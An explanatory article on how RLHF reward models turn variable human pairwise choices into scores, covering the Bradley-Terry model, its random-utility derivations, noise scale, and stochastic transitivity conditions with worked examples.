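# What variability in human choices means for reward models

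## How human choices become a reward score, and four reasons why choices vary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. This variability has several possible causes, but the standard reward model represents them all with the same kind of score.

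### From a pair of answers to a score

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. The developer first takes a model that has learnt to continue text and trains it on example conversations until it can follow a user's questions. Raters, the people whose choices serve as training data, then see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey with the same title, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the second reply. Developers collect comparisons because people usually find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

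Interfaces differ in how much a rater can express. Some offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others use an even number of steps, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that even early RLHF projects that used an eight-point scale reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model. The resulting data doesn't show whether a rater was certain or saw almost no difference between the two responses.

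The reward model is usually the language model itself with a small extra component that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A. No rater ever supplies this number. The developer infers it from the choices, using a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors by their wins and losses:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

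The logistic function σ converts the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), into the probability that a person will choose A. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so a score means something only in comparison with another score.

To fit the scores, the developer computes a loss for each comparison in the dataset:

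loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the chosen response scores two points below, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the average loss, which means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

In the last step the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Left unchecked, this can produce text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. As Liu and colleagues set it out, the quantity to maximise is

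average reward − τ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities depart from the old ones, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(gap/τ). The size of the reward gap therefore matters as well as its sign: a larger gap moves the model further. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly.

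AI systems now supply some of the comparisons, but human comparisons are still used in both training and evaluation. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers who help improve its models. The public site Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous responses, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (November 2026).

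### One choice share, four worlds

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot why their bread did not rise. Response A gives the right cause in two curt sentences. Response B is warm and encouraging but gets a detail wrong. One hundred raters each compare the two responses once, and 70 choose A. The choice share of A is the fraction of comparisons with B that A wins, which is 70% for this pool of raters. A choice share can also describe a single rater. At least four different situations could produce the 70% result.

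- World 1: every rater prefers A, but 30% of the time a rater skims, misreads or clicks the wrong button. These are choice errors, choices that misreport a preference the rater does hold.
- World 2: 40 raters prefer A. The other 60 are indifferent, meaning that they value the two responses equally, and they pick at random. On average that adds 30 labels for A and 30 for B.
- World 3: every rater cares about accuracy and about tone, and which one comes to mind varies. On 70% of occasions accuracy is salient and the rater prefers A; on the rest tone is salient and the same rater prefers B. This is context-dependent evaluation.
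- World 4: 70 raters always choose A and 30 always choose B. The name for such lasting differences in what people prefer is rater heterogeneity.

In worlds 1, 2 and 3, the figure of 70 is an average, and a new round of labels would typically give a result within four or five of it. In world 4, the same hundred people would produce exactly 70 again.

Now fit the Bradley-Terry model. With g for the reward gap, the total loss over the hundred labels is

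−70 ln σ(g) − 30 ln σ(−g)

and it reaches its minimum where σ(g) = 0.7. Solving for g gives ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), about 0.85. The calculation uses two counts, 70 and 30, and nothing about who gave which label or why. All four worlds supply those counts, so all four give a gap of 0.85.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes this point more generally. Comparison data encode only a conditional preference distribution, which gives the probability that one response wins for each prompt and pair of responses. Bradley-Terry training then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to that distribution. Two situations with the same distribution therefore produce the same fitted model, even if the choices vary for different reasons. More labels of this kind would estimate the 0.85 figure more precisely without revealing its cause.

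Real reward modelling seldom has a hundred labels on one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that raters typically compare any given response with another only once. The paper contrasts this with Arena, which then had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, over 26,000 for the average model. A reward model learns from features of the text, so labels on one pair inform the scores of similar pairs. The 70% share then applies to a whole class of pairs in which one response is curt but right and the other is kind but wrong. The network may not arrive at exactly 0.85, because it must also fit many other pairs. But if those pairs also have the same choice shares in all four worlds, it will arrive at the same number in each.

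The reward gap between A and B affects the language model in the same way whatever the reason the raters' choices varied. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to produce A or B. With τ at 1, the ideal trained model produces A seven times for every three times it produces B, which matches the split in the raters' choices. With τ at 0.1, the odds in favour of A rise to about 4,800 to 1, so the model almost never produces B. Whether that is a good outcome depends on why the choices varied.

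### Variation within a rater and between raters

Within-rater variation occurs when one person chooses differently on seeing the same pair repeatedly. Between-rater variation is the difference between people in how often each picks a given response over the long run. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that most research on annotator disagreement has focused on between-rater variation, treating differences as fairly stable and tied to who the annotator is. The same rater may also judge differently as the conditions of the work change.

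The two kinds add up exactly. Code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, let p be the pool's choice share, and let pᵢ be the choice share of rater i. Then, if every rater contributes equally,

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the total variance of a label, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all four worlds. The first term on the right is the within-rater variance, and the second is the between-rater variance.

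| World | Individual raters' choice shares for A | Within raters | Between raters | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, choice error | 70% for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 2, indifference | 100% for 40 raters, 50% for 60 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 3, context | 70% for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4, heterogeneity | 100% for 70 raters, 0% for 30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

With one label per rater, nobody can compute the split, because a single choice reveals almost nothing about how often that person would choose each response if asked many times. Repeated labels would immediately reveal world 4, but they would not distinguish world 1 from world 3, because every rater wavers to the same degree in both. Telling those two apart would take a different kind of data. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which records how raters read the responses before choosing, calls it a difficult question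 whether disagreement comes from differing opinions, low confidence or inconsistent annotation. In its data, re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping reading paths with disagreement. These associations don't show why raters disagreed, since a rater with a looping path could be confused, indifferent or torn.

### Why a developer would act differently in each world

Common practice tends to assume world 1. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) says the usual approach treats varied feedback as a noisy estimate of a single true preference. It contrasts this with a growing body of work that finds legitimate differences in values, which is closer to world 4. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

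In worlds 1 and 2 nobody prefers B, so training the model towards A wrongs no one, but the developer would want to take different steps in each. In world 1 the raters make mistakes, and the developer would want clearer instructions, more time per comparison or several votes on each pair. The gap of 0.85 there depends as much on how careless the raters were as on how good A is. If the error rate fell from 30% to 15%, the gap would roughly double, to 1.73, though nobody's opinion had changed. In world 2 better instructions would achieve little, because the 60 indifferent raters have made no mistake. A tie button would help, because the 30 votes for B wrongly suggest that some raters oppose A. With the button, the record would show 40 votes for A, none for B and 60 ties. A developer who saw that record could reasonably serve B where it had some other advantage, such as a lower cost, knowing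 that most people would not mind.

World 3 is different because the labels for B reflect something the raters value. The 70% depends on how often accuracy was salient during labelling. Suppose the chatbot's users are more often discouraged than curious, so that tone is salient 60% of the time. Those users would then choose A 40% of the time, the gap would be −0.41, and a model trained on the raters' labels would favour the wrong response. A developer would want to know what makes each consideration salient and let the reward depend on it, or write a response that is both right and kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, discuss an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts. They accept that treating this as a weak preference in training can be defensible if the variation comes from legitimate considerations whose weight shifts with context.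 But the same 75% could come from someone with no preference, or from the order in which the responses appeared on the screen, and a reward model should not learn from either.

In world 4, the developer must decide whom to satisfy, because thirty people want B every time and a model that always produces A disappoints them every time. More careful labelling cannot settle this. The developer could personalise the model, offer a setting for tone, or openly decide to follow the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a similar-looking case in which raters interpret the question differently. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater is consistent, so repeated labels would show the same pattern as world 4, but the right response is to clarify the question before personalising anything.

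A remedy that works in one world can be useless in another. In world 2, the common-sense rule of discarding inconsistent raters would remove the 60 who pick at random and leave the 40 who prefer A. In world 4 it would remove nobody. In worlds 1 and 3 all raters are equally inconsistent, so there is no better group to keep. On real data, this filtering can have large effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would presumably flip some close majorities too, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%.

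## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about variability

A reward model that turns a 70% choice share into a gap of 0.85 relies on some explanation of why the remaining 30% of choices went the other way. The usual explanation is that each response has a fixed value and each judgement adds something random to it. The Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly from one version of this explanation, but it also follows from quite different ones, so we can't tell from the formula alone what the random part is.

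### Deriving the formula

Suppose a rater's evaluation of response A is

U(A) = r(A) + ε(A)

where r(A) is a fixed score and ε(A) is random. The rater evaluates B in the same way and picks whichever comes out higher. Economists call this a random utility model: each choice maximises a utility that has a random part. One way to get Bradley-Terry is to assume that the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

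The proof is short in the form given by Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of a waiting time T, where T has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, like the wait for the next click of a Geiger counter. So A wins if r(A) − ln T(A) is greater than r(B) − ln T(B). Taking exponentials and inverting both sides gives

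T(A) / e^r(A) < T(B) / e^r(B)

Dividing a waiting time by e^r(A) is the same as making the counter click e^r(A) times as often. A therefore wins if its counter clicks before B's does. When two counters run side by side, the chance that the next click comes from A is A's share of the total click rate:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the middle expression in 1959 without assuming random utilities. His Choice Axiom instead restricts observable choices, requiring the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that each option has a weight, and that people choose it with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With two options and weights of e^r, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

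Three decades earlier, Louis Thurstone had proposed a normal version in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his theory a stimulus produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. If the impressions are independent and normal with the same spread s, then

P(A over B) = Φ((S(A) − S(B)) / (s√2))

where S(A) and S(B) are the average impressions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Case V, the simplest of the five cases Thurstone considered.

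A model that Dawkins proposed in 1969 works differently again. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for options the subject likes better, and the subject's level of excitation fluctuates. If the level passes only one threshold, the subject picks that option. If it passes both, the subject picks at random, and if it passes neither, the subject waits for another level. Yellott notes that all three models fit Dawkins's own data on paired choices very well. Their predictions are close when A beats B as often as B beats C:

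| Model | Share of A over C if both other shares are 70% | If both are 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| Thurstone, Case V | 85.3% | 99.95% |
| Dawkins's thresholds | 82.0% | 99.5% |

Reliably telling 82% from 84.5% would take well over a thousand comparisons of the same pair, while a typical preference dataset has one. Even more pairwise comparisons could not show that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, because Yellott proves that other error distributions give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs. Only choices among three or more options single the Gumbel out. A random amount that raises both evaluations equally, such as a rater's good mood, cancels out and does not affect the choice.

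### What the random part could be

The derivation works whatever ε stands for. It could be a momentary error, where the rater values the curt, correct answer about bread at r(A) but misjudges it by ε(A). It could be a real change of taste, where U(A) is what the answer is worth to the rater today and r(A) is an average over many days. Or it could be a difference between people, where each person has a steady liking for each response, made up of a common part r(A) and a personal part ε(A), and the only randomness is in who does the labelling. If the random parts are independent Gumbel variables, all three cases give the same probabilities when each rater gives one label.

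Thurstone used his law in more than one way. The 1927 paper describes a person to whom A seems better on one occasion and B on another. A year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he applied Case V to a group of observers who each judged a pair only once. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, he also warned against confusing the spread of impressions with ordinary observational error.

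Writing on reward models usually treats the random part as error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this view makes raters interchangeable. Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind it. Each response has a fixed "oracle" utility, each rater adds a personal bias, and the two biased values fully determine the rater's choice. The same equations would describe people with steady but different evaluations if the bias were called taste. Only the words "oracle" and "bias" imply that the raters are mistaken to different degrees. Sun and colleagues also note that one can derive the same model by placing the randomness elsewhere.

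The interpretation matters once a developer treats the fitted score as what people value and trains a language model to maximise it. If ε is error, a positive gap means that everyone is better off with A. If it is fluctuating taste, A is better on average but worse on some occasions. If it is personal taste, r(A) is an average over people, and 30% of them would be better off with B. Maximising that average also assumes that a unit of utility counts equally for everybody, which no set of choices can establish.

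### What the model rules out

Besides the shape of the random part, the standard reward model makes several assumptions that could fail separately.

- Each response has one score, the same for all raters. Raters may depart from it, but their departures must not carry over from one response to another. Someone who prefers the warm reply about bread should be no more likely than anyone else to prefer the warm reply about a flat tyre. This excludes any lasting taste for warmth, brevity or caution.
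- The noise scale, meaning the size of the random part, is the same for every rater, prompt and pair. The model has no room for a careful rater alongside a hurried one, or for a pair that is unusually hard to compare. Thurstone's full law gave each stimulus its own spread and let the two impressions be correlated, and Case V dropped both features.
- The other response matters only through its score. B may not seem warmer because it stands next to a curt answer. For this reason the shares for A-B and B-C fix the share for A-C exactly, as in the table, which is a stricter demand than strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that later sections take up.
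- The labels are independent. Training adds up the losses as though each label were a fresh draw. Suppose that 100 labels on very similar pairs come from ten raters who each give the same answer ten times. With independent labels, a gap of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.22, but here there are really only ten observations, and the standard error is about 0.69.
- A choice share near one half means nearly equal value. The formula gives 50% only when the gap is zero. A pair that splits raters into two passionate camps of equal size therefore gets the same gap as a pair that nobody can tell apart.

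At the other extreme, the model takes near-unanimity to mean a large difference in value. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements that nearly every rater would choose. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would choose both improvements at about the same rate, so the model would fit about the same difference in value to each, although the medical correction matters far more.

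Whitfill and Slocum also asked raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, with thinner tails, which they take as evidence against Bradley-Terry. That inference seems weak, because Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution of utility differences for a single pair, and amounts pooled over thousands of different pairs need not be logistic even if the model holds for each one. In another test, a model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict, but the result still suggests that the amounts contain information about strength of preference that the choices lack.

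### Large gap or small noise

Writing the noise scale s into the formula shows what choices can reveal about the size of a gap:

P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / s)

Suppose a pool of raters chooses A 60% of the time. The logistic function reaches 0.6 at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. A gap of 0.405 with a noise scale of 1 fits this share, and so does a gap of 4.05 with a noise scale of 10. The share therefore can't show whether the raters perceive a small difference with little noise or a large difference with a lot of noise. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because they identify only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale.

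Standard practice sets the scale s to 1. In *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note on choice models, Bierlaire points out that the scale still exists even though the data cannot reveal it. If s were the same everywhere, fixing it at 1 would do little harm, because dividing every score and the penalty strength τ by ten leaves the trained language model unchanged, and developers tune τ anyway.

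A reward model gets the relative size of reward gaps wrong when the noise scale varies between prompts. Suppose the noise scale is 1 for a prompt about pasta, where raters see differences clearly, and 10 for a prompt about tax law, which most of them know little about. If raters choose the better answer 60% of the time on both prompts, the reward model gives both pairs a gap of 0.405, although the true gap for the tax answers is 4.05. With τ at 1 and even starting odds, the language model learns to favour the better tax answer by 1.5 to 1, when the true gap calls for 57 to 1. Lowering τ to 0.1 would correct the tax odds, but it would also raise the pasta odds to 57 to 1, when they should be 1.5 to 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the scale differ between prompts, but confirms that multiplying a prompt's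 rewards and its noise scale by the same factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so separating the two takes information beyond the choices.

### Whether it is enough to get the order right

The most careful argument that a reward model does not need correct gaps is in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025). The paper first defends the Bradley-Terry model by showing that, if the model's assumptions hold and the true reward varies smoothly with features of the text, a neural network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true gaps, even though each response appears in only one comparison. The error bound for the gaps gets worse as choice shares approach 0 or 100%, so the paper advises comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

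They then argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to find good ones. Any increasing transformation of the true reward does this, even if it gets every choice probability wrong. This is a sensible answer to much of the criticism of Bradley-Terry, since it does not assume Gumbel errors. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already written that the Bradley-Terry model's underlying assumption "may rarely be satisfied".

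The argument is fully correct for some uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Squaring or stretching positive scores does not change which one is highest. The method in *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with a calibrated one that reflects where the response ranks among the starting model's outputs, so every increasing transformation of the original reward yields the same calibrated score.

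Sun and colleagues tested their proposal with best-of-N, choosing among 500 responses, in an experiment with more than 12,000 configurations. They trained Bradley-Terry models and ordinary classifiers on labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers' performance declined less as errors increased, while Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. They simulated the raters by taking true scores from an existing reward model and adding errors that became rarer as the gap between two responses' scores grew. This is a version of world 1, where one true preference exists and raters sometimes misreport it. The experiment therefore shows how the methods handle such errors, but provides little evidence about changing contexts or lasting disagreement.

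In most RLHF training, unlike in best-of-N, the size of the gap between two scores determines how far the language model moves, so two reward models that rank every response identically can produce very different language models. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example with two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A user would hardly notice the difference between them, yet with τ at 1, training on Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the odds of producing the second instead of the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues propose a transformed reward that keeps the same order but multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

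The sizes of rewards matter again when a developer adds several together. In another of their examples, one response beats the reference answer 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. A second response beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two responses' Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, so training does not favour the response that is good at both. Each reward model may rank the responses perfectly, but the rankings don't determine how much of one quality should make up for a lack of the other.

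Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result about trade-offs between prompts. A language model of limited capacity can't improve on every prompt at once. Choices between responses to the same prompt don't show which prompts matter most, so no algorithm that learns only from such choices can always find the best achievable model. When they tracked 100 validation examples during a run of direct preference optimisation, 27% ended with a higher loss than at the start, although the average loss fell. Training had traded performance on those examples for performance on others, without any data on whether that was worthwhile.

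A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still make training slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training takes a long time if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time grows tenfold when the variance of those scores falls a thousandfold. A less accurate reward model whose scores are more spread out can produce better results in the same time.

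The Bradley-Terry model can also put responses in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label depends only on the size of the true gap and rises with it, but this fails if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose response B is truly two points better than C, and A is one point better than C. B is long and technical, so the noise scale is 4 when raters compare it with C, and only 1 when they compare A with C. A then beats C 73% of the time, and B beats C 62% of the time. If the data contain no direct comparison of A with B, the model puts A half a point above B, even though B is better and raters chose the better response more often than not in both pairs.

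Sun and colleagues give a guarantee that a model which agrees with the labels also agrees with the true order, but it needs nearly clean data. Even with the most favourable constants, a model must agree with about 98.4% of the labels to be guaranteed to order half of all pairs correctly. When 70% of the choices on each pair favour the same option, no fixed ranking can agree with more than 70% of the labels. A reward model may well do much better in practice, because the guarantee describes the worst case, but the guarantee gives no assurance when choices vary a lot.

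All of this assumes that there is one true order to recover. In world 4, 70 raters hold one order and 30 hold another, and a reward model that ranks A first matches the majority's order. Halpern and colleagues show that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, the average share of comparisons each one wins, and with more than two responses, that ranking may not match any single rater's.

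## Conditions that choice frequencies must meet: stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality

The Bradley-Terry model can fit any choice share between 0 and 100% for a single pair of responses by adjusting the reward gap between them. Three responses are harder to fit because they form three pairs, each with its own choice share, but the model has only two gaps to adjust. The gap between A and C is the sum of the A-B and B-C gaps. So if people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the model predicts that they choose A over C 84.5% of the time.

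Psychologists and economists have studied several looser conditions on the three shares. Each condition follows from a different account of why choices vary, so a violation can rule out that account.

### From preferences to choice shares

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Every theory in which each option has a number and people prefer the option with the higher number implies transitivity. But this definition applies to a person's preferences at one moment, while a choice share summarises many choices. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober distinguish the inconsistency of wanting different things at different times from that of holding contradictory preferences at one time, and only the second violates transitivity.

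Three conditions, known together as stochastic transitivity, carry the idea over to choice shares. Suppose that A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and B wins at least half of its comparisons with C. Then

- weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) ≥ 1/2
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) ≥ the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C)
- strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

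Each condition must hold for any three options, labeled in any order. Some authors treat exact ties slightly differently, but this makes no practical difference with a finite number of choices.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies something much more exact, the product rule:

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A)

If a rater makes the three choices independently, the left side is the chance of the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A", and the right side is the chance of the opposite cycle. The rule also means that odds multiply, so odds of 7 to 3 for both A over B and B over C give odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, which is the 84.5% above.

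The triangle inequality comes from a different starting point:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The triangle inequality holds if each choice follows a strict ranking, meaning an order without ties, even if the ranking changes from one choice to the next. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, since otherwise the order would be A, B, C. So P(C over A) can't exceed P(B over A) + P(C over B), and rewriting this in terms of P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(A over C) gives the inequality. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, use the equivalent condition that P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) must lie between 1 and 2. Every strict ranking satisfies either one or two of these three preferences, so the sum, which is the average number satisfied, must also lie between 1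 and 2.

The table gives the smallest share for A over C that each condition allows. Bradley-Terry allows only one value.

| Shares for A-B and B-C | Triangle | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% and 66.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% | exactly 80% |
| 70% and 70% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 70% | exactly 84.5% |
| 80% and 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | exactly 85.7% |
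| 90% and 90% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% | exactly 98.8% |

Weak transitivity requires at least 50% in every row, regardless of how large the majorities are. The triangle inequality is looser when the two shares add up to less than 150% and stricter when they add up to more.

### Two advisers

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two places for each meeting. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her shares for A-B, B-C and A-C are therefore 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which break weak transitivity. Jim starts to doubt that she is rational.

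She explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, so her ranking from nearest to farthest is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and the ranking is B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches next to the coffee shop, and it is C, A, B. A is therefore nearer than B on two of the three days, B is nearer than C on two, and C is nearer than A on two. Each choice follows a transitive ranking, and the cycle appears only when Jim adds up the days.

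Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity, but he can't be choosing by distance. If he were, B would be nearer than A at most 10% of the time, and C would be nearer than B at most 10% of the time, so C could be nearer than A at most 20% of the time. But he picks C over A 30% of the time. No mixture of strict rankings, by distance or anything else, can produce these frequencies.

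Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only his rationality, of the two, is open to question. But their mixture model doesn't allow for mistakes, so his choices are weaker evidence against him than they seem. Someone who always ranks the places A, B, C, but picks the wrong one 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C, would have exactly his shares. It would be odd to make the most mistakes when comparing the best place with the worst, but that person's preferences would not be cyclical.

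The Marquis de Condorcet described the first adviser's pattern in 1785 as a problem for voting. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then each response beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The arithmetic is the same as in the adviser's case, but the three rankings come from different people instead of from one adviser on different days.

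A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons on the three pairs gives all three responses the same score, since each wins half of its comparisons. The model therefore predicts an even split on pairs that actually divide two to one. A pool of indifferent raters would produce the same scores. More data would not help, because no assignment of one score to each response can represent a cycle. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) call the assumption of a single overall ranking relatively strong and develop a model without it.

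### The model behind each condition

Each condition describes what one class of models can produce. In the table, u(A) is the value of option A and F is a function that turns values into choice shares.

| Condition | Class of models | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | Bradley-Terry | σ(r(A) − r(B)) |
| Strong transitivity | Simple scalability | F(u(A), u(B)), rising with u(A) and falling with u(B) |
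| Moderate transitivity | Moderate utility | F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)), where d is a distance |
| Weak transitivity | Weak utility | The same formula, but d need not behave like a distance |
| Triangle inequality | Mixture of strict rankings | The probability of a ranking with A above B |

The pairing is exact in the first four rows, except for shares of exactly 0% or 100% in the first two. In the last row, it is exact only for five or fewer options.

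Under simple scalability, a single number represents everything about a response that affects the choice. If A is worth more than B, then replacing B with A in a comparison with C must raise the share of choices won against C, and strong transitivity follows. Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's Case V and every other model that adds independent, identically distributed errors to fixed scores satisfy simple scalability. A violation of strong transitivity is therefore evidence against all of them, and replacing the logistic curve with another curve would not repair the reward model.

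Strong transitivity fails in a predictable way when some pairs are harder to compare than others. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, retells an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and chooses each 50% of the time. The shopkeeper then brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child chooses it over the plain one 100% of the time, but still can't decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, while moderate transitivity requires this only about half the time.

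Moderate utility, a model proposed by the psychologist Henry Halff in 1976, accounts for this by dividing the difference in value by a distance between the options. The two bicycles are close together, so a small difference in value decides the choice. The pony is far from both, so the same difference hardly matters. The distance acts as a noise scale specific to each pair and represents comparison difficulty. The effect also appears in judgments that don't involve taste. When Tversky and Russo asked people which of two rectangles had the larger area, people chose correctly 85% of the time when the shapes were similar, but only 67% of the time when the shapes differed and the gap in area was the same.

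He and Natenzon prove that a set of choice shares fits this model if and only if it is moderately transitive. Half of the proof takes a few lines. Write s(A, B) for the strength of preference, (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B). When A is worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C,

u(A) − u(C) = d(A, B) × s(A, B) + d(B, C) × s(B, C)

The right side is at least the smaller of the two strengths times the sum of the two distances. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so that sum is at least d(A, C). Dividing by d(A, C) shows that s(A, C) is at least the smaller of the other two strengths, which is moderate transitivity. Weak utility does not include the requirement on distances, so A and C may be extremely hard to compare even though each is easy to compare with B. It requires only that the more valuable option is chosen at least half the time.

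The model also constrains the missing comparison in an example from the previous section. Response B was truly two points better than C, A was one point better than C, and the noise scale was 4 for B-C but only 1 for A-C. Raters never compared A with B, and the Bradley-Terry model wrongly put A first. If the noise scales behave like distances, the one for A-B must lie between 3 and 5, so raters who did compare the two would choose B between 55% and 58% of the time. Their choices would reveal a violation of strong transitivity, which would require B to beat C at least as often as A does, because B usually beats A. A beats C 73% of the time, but B does so only 62% of the time. Adding the A-B comparisons might still not correct the order. With a noise scale of 5, B beats both of its rivals head to head, but A wins 59.1% of its comparisons on average and B 58.6%. A Bradley-Terry model trained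 on equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks the responses by these averages, the Borda scores, so it still puts A first.

Mixtures of strict rankings take no account of difficulty, because only the ranking that applies varies. Economists often call these random utility models, a term that causes confusion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) states that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and finds significant violations of that condition in every language model and dataset it tests. The statement is true if the random parts of the utilities are independent and identically distributed, which is the case its tests address. He and Natenzon show that if the random parts are jointly normal but may be correlated or differ in spread, as in Thurstone's full law, the result is a moderate utility model whose distance is the standard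 deviation of the difference between two evaluations. If the random parts may have any joint distribution without ties, the model is equivalent to a mixture of strict rankings, as *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) explains. It can then break even weak transitivity, as Jim's adviser does.

### What implies what

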